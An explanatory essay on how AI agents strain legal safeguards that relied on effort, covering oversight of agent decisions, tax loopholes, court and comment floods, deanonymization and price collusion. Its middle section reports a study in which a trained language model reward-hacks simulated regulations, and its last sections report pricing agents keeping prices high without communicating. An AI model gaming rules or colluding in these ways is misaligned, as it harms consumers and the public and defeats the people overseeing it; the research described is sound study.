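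Company accounts require a stricter form of sign-off. Under America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

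No chief executive reads every entry in the accounts. She relies on the people who prepared them, some of whom know which figures are doubtful and may warn her or refuse to approve their own part. If AI agents prepare the accounts, she may lose those warnings. She also certifies the accounts only to the best of her knowledge, so it is easier for her to sign honestly when nobody has told her about a problem. Her duty to evaluate the financial controls is a more robust safeguard, because she can have somebody test them however many entries there are.

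Courts do not always accept the volume of information as an excuse. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), an Australian judge found that directors of the Centro property group had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had received many documents, but the judge held that a board can control how much information it receives. *Law at the Speed of AI*, which cites the case, argues that a responsible director could not authorise an unpredictable agent without limiting its authority and keeping a way to revoke that authority.

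### Two minutes per decision

Suppose an insurer requires a claims officer to approve every decision. If each approval takes two minutes, she can approve 240 in an eight-hour day without a break. If a human clerk decides 40 claims a day, one officer can check the work of six clerks. An AI agent that decides 10,000 claims a day does the work of 250 clerks, and the insurer would need 42 officers to check it.

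If the insurer keeps one officer, she has less than three seconds for each claim. She could instead spend two minutes on each of 240 claims and approve the other 9,760 decisions without checking them. If 1 per cent of the agent's decisions are wrong, it makes 100 mistakes a day, and a random selection of 240 would include two or three of them. The rule that an officer must approve every decision worked because clerks were slow. Once an agent replaces the clerks, the rule fails unless the insurer hires many more officers.

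### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

More time would not be enough if reviewers trust the machine too much. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right grade 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The radiologists were doing their normal kind of work, though they knew it was an experiment and no patient depended on the result.

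Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main part of that experiment were wrong. A good agent makes far fewer mistakes, which can make each one harder to notice. In a 2005 study of visual search, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. An officer who has approved 500 correct decisions in a row may well read the next one less carefully too, although reviewing a claim is different from searching a picture.

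In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies can also do harm by making officials more comfortable adopting a flawed system and by shifting blame for its mistakes to the frontline worker who reviews its decisions. The claims officer with three seconds per decision would be in this position. Green would require an agency first to justify using an algorithm, and then to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

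A named reviewer can still be useful because she gives customers someone to appeal to. If she is personally responsible, she also has a reason to demand more time or a slower agent, but she can act on it only if her employer lets her refuse. An officer who would be fired for approving only 240 claims a day takes the blame without gaining any control.

### Review of rare and irreversible acts

Companies can avoid much of this problem by keeping human review for acts that are rare and hard to undo, such as deleting a customer database or refusing to pay for urgent surgery. If only 20 of the insurer's 10,000 daily decisions need review, one officer has 24 minutes for each. Article 14 already singles out remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

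If the agent decides which acts need review, an act that it wrongly considers harmless goes ahead unchecked. A fixed rule in separate software is safer, such as one that holds every payment above $50,000 for approval. An agent could stay below the limit by splitting a payment, as launderers do to avoid bank reports, so the rule should also cover the day's total to each recipient.

This approach does little about harm that builds up from many small acts. No officer would spend 24 minutes on one of the investment adviser's $12 deductions, although together they came to $2.4 million. Random sampling suits such cases better.

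Reviewers who see few mistakes also need practice. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss. An insurer could plant wrong decisions among those its officer reviews, and remove them before they reach a customer. This would provide the kind of evidence Green asks for. If the officer misses half of the planted mistakes, she needs more time, better information or fewer cases, and the insurer cannot yet rely much on her signature to protect customers.

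## Protections that rest on the cost of effort

AI agents could overwhelm tax offices, courts and public archives, as they already overwhelm the claims officer. The law lets almost anybody rearrange a business to pay less tax, sue a public body, comment on a planned regulation or read old court files. Few people used to do these things because they required skill, money or tedious work, all latent constraints in Surden's sense.

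### Why most people leave loopholes alone

A loophole is a way of obeying a rule's words while defeating its purpose. Suppose a country exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees from a payroll tax to help small businesses. A company with 500 employees could split itself into 11 companies of about 45 people each and stop paying. The tax scholar Victor Fleischer calls this regulatory arbitrage, because it exploits a gap between what a deal does economically and how the law treats it.

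Fleischer asked in 2010 why people do not use regulatory arbitrage more often. *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) lists the five types of constraint he identified: legal, professional, ethical, and political constraints, and transaction costs. In the payroll example, a judge might treat the 11 companies as one. The owner's accountant might refuse to sign off on the plan, the owner might think it shabby, and newspapers might report it. Lawyers would also charge a lot to set it up.

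Legal fees alone keep many people from using tax loopholes. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) sets out the steps of 36 known American tax schemes, most of them from the tax authority's public list. Each took an expert at least nine hours, and many such experts charge more than $1,000 an hour. A household that could save $2,000 a year would not spend $9,000 to find out how. If an AI agent did the work for $50, the household would gain, and a million such households would cost the government $2 billion a year. Legislators may have tolerated a loophole like this because only a few rich people could afford to use it.

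Advisers can spread their costs by selling one scheme to many clients, as large accountancy firms did with tax shelters in the 1990s. But widespread selling attracts attention, which puts the adviser's reputation and licence at risk. KPMG paid $456 million in 2005 to settle a criminal case over its shelters. A household's own AI agent has no licence to lose and doesn't need to advertise.

Some of the work remains even with agents. The owner of the 11 companies still needs 11 payrolls and 11 sets of accounts, and has to persuade the bank to lend to all of them. As with returned lamps, the protection lasts longer where somebody has to do something physical or get another person's agreement, and it is weakest where a taxpayer only has to fill in a form differently.

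### Training a model on rules with known holes

Language models may be good at finding loopholes because developers train them to earn high scores, a method called reinforcement learning. Models often learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) point out that regulations resemble scoring systems, since both attach consequences to measurable things and capture only part of what their designers wanted. They tested whether a model trained on a set of rules would find the loopholes without being asked.

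The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real ones, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, as they stood before known loopholes were closed. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds.

The model being trained was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba. In each round, it read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans in ordinary language. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, worked out what each plan would lead to and scored it. When a plan succeeded through a loophole, the software added a patch, an extra rule that closed the loophole, before the next round.

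One of the systems reproduces an airline's ticket conditions. The traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The trained model's plan included hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to a place beyond the real destination and leaving at the connection. The plan also included taking only hand luggage, because a checked bag would continue to the ticketed destination. It exploited nine of the ten gaps on the researchers' list.

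Across the 32 real systems, the model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the known loopholes, and about 91 per cent of the strategies it found matched a known loophole. For American drug patents, it first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then practices that bills now before Congress would ban.

The training probably contributed less to this result than the paper's title suggests. The same model without training found 53.75 per cent with the same number of attempts, and in the invented worlds it did better than the trained version, by 60.6 to 52.1 per cent. The model may also have remembered some real loopholes that newspapers and web forums had described, although memory cannot easily explain its success in worlds invented for the experiment. A language model matched strategies to loopholes and agreed with human reviewers on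 93 of 100 pairs, but nobody tested whether the strategies would hold up in court.

Liu and colleagues then continued five of the real systems for 100 rounds instead of ten, to test whether patching would eventually close all the loopholes. Scores mostly peaked early, and in the final round the pass rate was zero in four of the five, so the patches apparently blocked much of what the model tried. But the model still found 65 separate loopholes in the airline's conditions alone. Its later plans often adapted an old trick to fit the wording of the patch. By the end, the airline's conditions had 54 patches, which honest travellers would also have to read.

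Raising the penalties in the scoring system to 20 times their original size delayed the model's first discovery of a loophole but had little effect on how many it found. The professional and ethical constraints that Fleischer describes were also weak. Models often refused when the researchers asked outright for weaknesses in a regulation, but almost never when asked to maximise a score, though a tax adviser would see that these could be the same request. When the researchers asked the trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it identified only 37 per cent as exploitative.

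### Flaws that nobody had noticed

The ability to find loopholes that regulators already know about is easier to test than the ability to find new ones. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) studied new flaws, which they named after software flaws that the maker has had zero days to fix. A legal zero-day is a newly discovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption immediately, before any lawsuit, and takes weeks or months to repair.

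The main example comes from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017, after somebody checked this unchanged rule against other countries' citizenship laws, several members learned that they held a second nationality, often inherited from a parent. The deputy prime minister lost his seat and regained it in a by-election, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

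Sadler and Sherburn tested whether AI models could find flaws that lawyers had introduced into real statutes through small, damaging changes. One lawyer narrowed some definitions so that the statute no longer covered conduct it should have banned, though the new wording looked unremarkable. The best of six models, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10 per cent of the flaws. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, notes that the test had only nine puzzles, that no model solved four of them, and that the models could not search the internet. The models date from spring 2025, so the result is now mainly a baseline.

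By October 2026, Ringe and Folkerts had used language models to find what they call a substantial number of unrecorded flaws in German law (*Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, 2026). The German constitution requires every government regulation to cite the part of a statute that authorises it, and any provision outside the cited authority is void. In July 2026 the government amended its regulation on occupational diseases to make an expert council's working papers confidential. It cited subsection 1 of the relevant statute, but the power to regulate the council is in subsection 1a. A lawyer who wanted to see those papers could therefore argue that the confidentiality clause is void.

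A German court might still uphold the clause, and Ringe and Folkerts accept that courts neutralize most such exploits through interpretation. They published only flaws that they thought would do no serious harm. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) describes the work as an early stage of something that is definitely coming. The example required more patience than legal brilliance, since any law student could compare a citation with a statute, but few clients would pay one to check thousands of regulations in the hope of finding a mistake.

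### Rules, standards and anti-avoidance clauses

The payroll exemption is a rule because it sets its threshold in advance, at 50 employees. A standard, such as an exemption for "genuinely small businesses", leaves it to later judgment which businesses qualify. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so rules are better for conduct that happens often.

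Rules are also easier to get around than standards. Suppose the legislature responds to the 11 companies by counting companies as one whenever the same person owns more than half of each. The owner's agent suggests that he keep 49 per cent and give the rest to trusted relatives. A judge applying the standard could still treat the 11 companies as one business with 500 employees and make it pay. But under the standard, a baker with 45 employees and a half-share in her brother's café would no longer know whether she is exempt, and might have to pay a lawyer to tell her.

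Many countries combine the benefits of both by adding a general anti-avoidance clause to detailed tax rules. The baker can rely on the limit of 50, while the tax authority can ignore an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape it. Britain introduced such a clause in 2013. It applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion before using it. The British test depends on what one could reasonably conclude about the arrangement's purpose, so a company probably couldn't defend itself by saying that an agent had thought of it.

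The clause deters avoidance only if the authority uses it often enough. Since 2016 Britain has charged a penalty of up to 60 per cent of the tax avoided. At the maximum penalty, and ignoring legal fees, a scheme to avoid £100 of tax gains the taxpayer £100 if it survives and costs him £60 if it fails, so it is worth trying unless the chance of a successful challenge exceeds 62.5 per cent. A tax office that can fight 100 cases a year could reach that rate against 150 schemes but not against 10,000.

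If the 10,000 schemes are identical, one court ruling can deal with all of them. But agents could design a slightly different scheme for each client, so that the tax office has to argue each case separately. This would weaken the clause, which depends on schemes being few or alike, but it would still have some effect because the tax office could challenge the largest schemes.

Legislators cannot replace every rule with a standard. American courts strike down criminal statutes that are too vague for an ordinary person to understand, and a standard gives officials more room to favour their friends. When a breach leads to prison or millions of people need a quick answer, legislators will probably have to keep writing rules and look harder for gaps in them.

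### Searching a draft before it becomes law

Legislators can use the same models to find loopholes first. Software companies already do something similar. Shapiro (2026) recalls in *Posting Through the Singularity* that Microsoft began using a program called a model checker to catch faults in device drivers before they went on sale. Such faults had been crashing Windows. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, apply the idea to tax by translating the law into a formal language that planning software can search. Blair-Stanek and colleagues consider that translation costly and prefer to have language models read the law as written. Liu and colleagues suggest training a model against a draft law, as they did with their simulated rules.

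A ministry that searches a draft law with a model can close most of the loopholes that taxpayers would find with the same model. Suppose a draft contains 20 loopholes and the ministry's model finds 12, roughly the rate in Liu's experiment. A taxpayer who runs that model on the finished law will mostly find the 12 that the ministry has already closed. If he uses an equally good model whose findings are independent of the first model's, he can expect to find about five of the remaining eight. A better model released two years later may find all eight. The ministry should therefore search with several models, including any that taxpayers commonly use, and search again whenever a much better one is released.

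Someone would still have to check the results. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of their 36 schemes so that it could not work. OpenAI's o3 classified 12 of the broken schemes as viable, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 20. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, produced what appears to be a new scheme that works. These models are now old, but a ministry that received 500 suggestions from a newer one would still need tax lawyers to find out which ones worked.

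Finding a loophole also doesn't close it. Congress took 19 years to close the first of the loopholes that Liu's model rediscovered in the 1984 American drug-patent statute. The people who profit from a loophole often lobby to keep it. Diakopoulos wants governments to scan existing laws as well as new drafts, which seems right, but a public list of open loopholes would be dangerous if the legislature did nothing. Changing a popular tax break, which requires a legislative majority, is much harder than correcting a faulty citation, which the German government could do by reissuing one clause.

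### Courts with no entrance fee

A weak legal argument takes up the other side's time even when it loses, because somebody has to read it and explain what is wrong. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Legal Advice Overwhelms Bavarian Social Courts* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, people in Bavaria who used AI for legal advice have brought a surge of unfounded claims to the social courts, which hear disputes over pensions, health insurance and welfare benefits. The AI tools handle this area of law poorly, and the extra claims have caused significant delays.

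Germany's social courts were unusually exposed because the main burden on a claimant was writing the claim. People who claim a benefit pay no court fee and need no lawyer in the lower social courts, and the judge has to investigate the facts. Elsewhere, the French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases involving citations and other material invented by AI. It passed 500 cases before the end of 2025, and in each one somebody had to check the invented material.

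More lawsuits are not necessarily bad. A widow who was too intimidated to challenge a wrong pension decision may now do so with an agent's help. Kolt expects agents to become "consumers of law", demanding refunds and filing suits for their principals. Some of those suits will be justified, and companies that used to ignore small debts they owe may start paying them.

A court might still become worse for everybody. Suppose it can decide 1,000 claims a year and receives 1,000, of which 300 are well founded. Agents raise the total to 1,500, including 350 well-founded claims. The extra 50 come from people who need help, but the court now falls behind by 500 claims a year. After two years, a new claimant waits a year before anybody looks at the file.

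### Comments from people who never wrote them

American agencies must usually publish a planned regulation and let the public comment. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission planned to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites' traffic over others', and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had spent $4.2 million, or roughly 50 cents per comment, on a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal had used software to send another 7.7 million under invented names.

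Copied comments did less damage than one might expect from their number, because an agency does not count comments as votes. It has to respond to significant points, and a million copies of one letter need only one response. Staff can also spot copies easily. That defence was already weakening in 2019, when Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government and withdrew them.

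In June 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters, and its board narrowly rejected the plan. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the emails came through CiviClick, a campaign platform that uses AI. Agency staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written anything. It is hard to know whether the emails changed any votes, since many real residents and businesses also opposed the plan.

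Varied comments burden an agency more than copies do, even if real people approve every one. If reading a comment and checking its argument takes ten minutes, 2,000 comments take 333 hours. AI agents could write 200,000 comments that each raise a different technical point, and checking them would take one person more than 18 working years. The agency can use language models to group the arguments, but if it overlooks a good one, a court may overturn the regulation.

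### The price of limits

Public records requests have a similar imbalance, because an agent can write in seconds a request that takes an official days to answer. Under British law, a central government department can refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of work. It can count similar requests together toward that limit if they arrive within 60 working days from one person, or from several people acting together. An agent could spread its requests over many names, as Michael Smith spread his streams over many accounts, and the department would then have to show that the requesters were acting together.

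Any limit that stops unfounded requests will also stop some good ones. Suppose the court with 1,500 claims charges a €100 fee that deters 60 per cent of people with unfounded claims and 20 per cent of those with good ones. It then receives 460 unfounded claims and 280 good ones, and can easily decide them all. But 70 people with good claims have given up, and fewer good claims reach a judge than before agents existed. The court could waive the fee for poor people, but in a welfare court nearly everyone might qualify.

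Caps on numbers may not reduce the total, as a case from outside the law shows. In October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before publication, limited each person to two submissions a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope. *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October. A cap per person restrains the few who submit a great deal but does little when many more people each submit one or two papers.

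A general cap on filings can do more harm in court than in scientific publishing. Someone who receives three unlawful benefit decisions in a month but can challenge only two may be unable to pay the rent, whereas a scientist loses little by holding a third paper until next month. Courts therefore usually restrict people individually, after a judge finds that they have repeatedly brought hopeless cases. This is fairer than a general cap, but it takes a judge's time and does not stop 500 unconnected people from each bringing one bad claim on an agent's advice.

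It may be better to make honest use easy and misuse difficult or expensive. A court could check claimants' identities, use software to confirm that every cited case exists before accepting a document, and charge a fee only after a judge finds a claim hopeless. The widow with a good pension claim could still file, unless she has no identity papers or the prospect of a fee frightens her. If the number of good claims kept growing, the court would still need more judges, an expense that comes with giving people rights they can use.

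### Practical obscurity

The difficulty of finding public records used to protect the privacy of the people named in them. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists had asked the FBI for its record of the arrests and convictions of a man whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Much of the information was already public in courthouses and police stations around the country, so the journalists argued that he had no privacy interest in it.

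The Supreme Court disagreed and let the FBI withhold the record. It saw a vast difference between scattered documents that someone might find after a diligent search and a computerised summary in one place, and it said the scattered documents had a "practical obscurity". The judgment stopped people from using the freedom of information law to get the government's summary but not from compiling their own, which commercial background-check companies later did on a large scale.

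Judges can change the rules when records that were once hard to find become easy to find. In 1996 a US federal appeals court ordered the government to release police photographs of defendants who had already appeared in open court. Twenty years later the same court reversed its position, partly because such photographs, once forgotten in newspaper archives, now stay online where anyone can find them. Federal courts have also deliberately kept some records inconvenient to access. In most immigration and social security cases, people not involved in the case can read the full electronic file at the courthouse, but from home they can see only the judge's rulings and the list of documents. An AI agent therefore cannot collect thousands of these files unless somebody travels to the courthouse.

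### Putting names to anonymous text

In an example from Surden, the effort of gathering and analysing scattered information has helped protect anonymity. People who write under a false name often reveal their profession, home town or children's ages, a little at a time. A determined investigator could sometimes identify them, but it might take her a day, so she would do it only if the writer was important.

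Language models have greatly reduced this effort. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues reported in *Beyond Memorization* that GPT-4 could infer personal details, such as location and income, from Reddit users' comments. Its first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and it cost roughly a hundredth as much as human investigators. Knowing that somebody is a nurse in Leeds does not identify her, but later experiments went further.

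In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing identifying details. Tianshi Li (2026) looked at 24 in which scientists described a particular piece of research. An AI agent with web search linked six of them to specific published work, which pointed to the scientist. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. It correctly identified about two-thirds of them, for $1 to $4 each, and about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong.

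The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real identities, which let the researchers check the answers. The researchers removed those links before the test. People trying hard to stay hidden probably give away less. Somebody who has posted only twice may be impossible to identify. Even so, Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who write online under false names.

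The change matters most for people whom nobody would have bothered to investigate. Naming the users of a forum with 100,000 accounts would cost $15 million at $150 each for a human investigator's time, but $300,000 at $3 each for the agent. If the agent performed as well as it did on Hacker News, it would name about 67,000 people correctly and more than 7,000 wrongly, though it would probably do worse with so many candidates. An employer looking for the author of an anonymous complaint might therefore punish an innocent employee. Police could also use these tools, which raises the separate question of how much cheap surveillance the law should allow.

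Some privacy laws take into account how hard it is to identify someone. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, information is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, considering the cost, the time required and the available technology. Because this standard depends on the effort required, it covers more information as identification gets easier. Interviews that counted as anonymous in 2020 may now be personal data. This helps protect files an organisation still controls, but it cannot retrieve copies that strangers have already downloaded.

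Under American health privacy law, a hospital can treat records as anonymous once it has removed 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names and telephone numbers, provided it does not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. The list is easy to follow, but it does not change when AI models improve. A doctor's note about an unusual accident could meet both conditions and still identify the patient.

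Britain has made it a crime to re-identify people from anonymised personal data without the permission of whoever anonymised it, subject to some defences. The ban may restrain universities and companies with a reputation to protect. It is much weaker against a person who runs a model at home and tells nobody, because the victim may never find out. It is safer to keep sensitive interviews and medical notes off the open internet and let approved researchers read them on a computer they cannot copy from. This brings back some of the old inconvenience and also shuts out students and journalists who would have done no harm.

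## Collusion laws that rely on people having to communicate

Competition law also depends on collusion being difficult without communication. Two bakers who want to raise bread prices together usually have to talk first, and the conversation leaves evidence such as emails, phone records and witnesses. Competition authorities have built their cases on that evidence for more than a century. AI agents that set prices may be able to keep them high without communicating.

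### Why high prices alone are legal

Section 1 of America's Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and the courts read this as a ban on agreements between competitors. Rivals who fix prices over the phone can go to prison, but tacit collusion, in which they keep prices high just by watching and reacting to one another, is legal. Joseph Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019) quotes Judge Richard Posner's remark that the Act "does not require sellers to compete".

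Courts look for evidence that firms communicated for practical reasons. Suppose two petrol stations raise their prices on the same morning. Crude oil may have become more expensive, or one owner may have raised her price hoping that the other would follow. The prices look the same either way, and a court can't directly observe the owners' intentions. A remedy would also be difficult, because a judge can hardly order a station to ignore how its competitors will react.

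Because the law focuses on agreements, it leaves some harmful tacit collusion unpunished. This matters little if people seldom manage to collude without communicating. A 2013 review by Jan Potters and Sigrid Suetens found that tacit collusion in early laboratory experiments was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. Some later experiments found more of it among three or four people. The law's approach depends on a latent constraint, the difficulty of coordinating without communicating.

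### A price game with two shops

Harrington gives an example in which two shops sell the same goods and each can charge a low price or a high one. Their profits, read here as thousands of dollars a week, are:

| | Shop B charges the low price | Shop B charges the high price |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A charges the low price** | A earns 2, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 1 |
| **Shop A charges the high price** | A earns 1, B earns 6 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

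If the shops competed for only one week, each would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other did. Over many weeks, a shop can make its price depend on what the other has done. Suppose both start high, and each switches to the low price for good once it notices that the other has cut. Write δ for the value today of a dollar of profit next week. It is below 1 because owners prefer money sooner and because the market might disappear. If the rival takes *k* weeks to react, a shop that cuts its price earns 6 a week for *k* weeks and 2 a week afterwards, instead of 4 throughout. Keeping the high price pays if

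4 ≥ 6(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ

which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ ½. If δ is 0.9, as it might be for a fashionable toy, the high price survives as long as the rival reacts within six weeks.

Two shops can therefore afford to be slow. With more sellers, undercutting is more tempting and speed matters more. Write *C* for a shop's weekly profit when everybody charges the high price, *N* for its profit when everybody charges the low one, and *D* for what it earns while undercutting the others. The condition becomes

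δᵏ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*)

Suppose there are ten shops, *C* is still 4 and *N* is still 2, but a shop that undercuts the other nine takes all their customers and earns 40. The right-hand side is now 36/38, or about 0.95, so the others must react within about three and a half days. Agents that check prices every hour would be fast enough, but managers who compare them every Monday would not, because a shop could cut its price on Monday afternoon and get extra sales for almost a week.

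The condition shows only that a high price can last once the shops have reached it. A low price can last too, because if every shop charges it, none gains by raising its own. People usually get from the low price to the high one by talking. Experiments are needed to find out whether software can get there without talking.

### Programs that learned by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested a simple kind of AI called Q-learning. Two programs sold competing products, each choosing among 15 prices. Each program kept a table with a value for every price it could charge after every possible pair of prices in the previous period, or 3,375 entries in all. After each period it updated one entry:

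new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value available next period)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The programs chose prices at random at first, then gradually shifted to whichever price had the highest value. They could not exchange messages, and nobody had told them to collude.

Over the 1,000 sessions in each experiment, the programs ended up with an average of 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist owning both firms would have made, depending on the settings. If one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Programs that had no memory, or that gave very little weight to future profits, priced almost competitively, which suggests that the high prices came from the threat of retaliation and not from a failure to learn. With four sellers, the programs still obtained 56 per cent of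 the possible extra profit.

At typical settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about 19 months at one price a minute. Few shops would tolerate partly random prices for that long. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. When they paired trained programs with new opponents, the extra profit fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

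### German petrol stations

Evidence from outside the laboratory is valuable because real markets have changing costs, new competitors and customers with habits. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise their study, with Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu, of German petrol stations. These stations must report their prices to a public database, and AI pricing software became widely available to them in 2017.

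The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day or faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified. Adopters might differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, which an individual station does not control.

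Adoption raised stations' margins by roughly 15 per cent, and the effect was much larger for stations with competitors than for those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all had adopted than where none had. After adopting, stations in these markets were more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

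This is strong evidence that the software weakened competition, but it does not show how. Nobody outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations used the same program, which might have shared information between them. The public database also makes the petrol market unusually easy to monitor with software.

### Language models set prices

Language models do not need a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 periods, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could not communicate with each other.

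Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first included repeated reminders not to undermine profitability, and the second included a reminder that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the first set led to higher prices, and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either reminder without thinking about competition law.

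One reason may be that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then set a higher price.

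In February 2026 they repeated the test with the profit-focused wording and a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. The agents made about 43 per cent of the possible extra profit. The newer model therefore colluded less successfully than GPT-4 had, but it still priced well above the competitive level.

People also collude tacitly in two-seller markets, so these results do not show that language models are better at it. They do answer the objection about learning time. The objection that the agents were identical is harder to dismiss. When Fish and colleagues gave the two agents different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the more aggressive wording earned more. Sellers therefore have a reason to choose that wording, and if they all did, prices would fall somewhat. Both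 agents also still ran on GPT-4. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in highly stylised markets, and that there is little public data because firms have only recently started using language models for pricing.

Pricing software can also make a market more competitive. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition policy, summarises the arguments for this. Rents that respond faster to market conditions may fall sooner in a recession, and a cartel member with better forecasts may be tempted to undercut the others when it expects high demand. In the shop game, a good forecast raises *D* in the weeks when cheating is most profitable.

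### RealPage and shared data

The main American case so far concerns software that competitors shared. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that landlords supplied confidential lease information, which the program used to help them align their rents. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) describes the case as among the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software.

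RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025) in the Associated Press. It agreed to three years of supervision by a monitor, and to stop using competitors' confidential data when its software recommends a rent. It may still train its models on such data, except data from active leases. According to a court filing by the US Department of Justice, RealPage also may not survey landlords by phone or email for confidential information, or host discussions between them about pricing strategies. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May.

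The government could bring this case without showing that the landlords had met, because they had all signed up with one company and given it their data. But the settlement would not affect two landlords whose own agents read advertised rents on a public website and learn to keep rents high, because those landlords have exchanged no confidential data and have no company in common.

### California's AB 325

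California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers shared pricing tools in every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends.

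The definition might cover two shops that rent the same language model and show it each other's prices. That alone would not break the law, which also requires conspiracy or coercion. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis website, suggests that AB 325 may therefore ban little that was not already illegal. Morgan Lewis (2025), another law firm, reports that legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that use competitors' non-public data.

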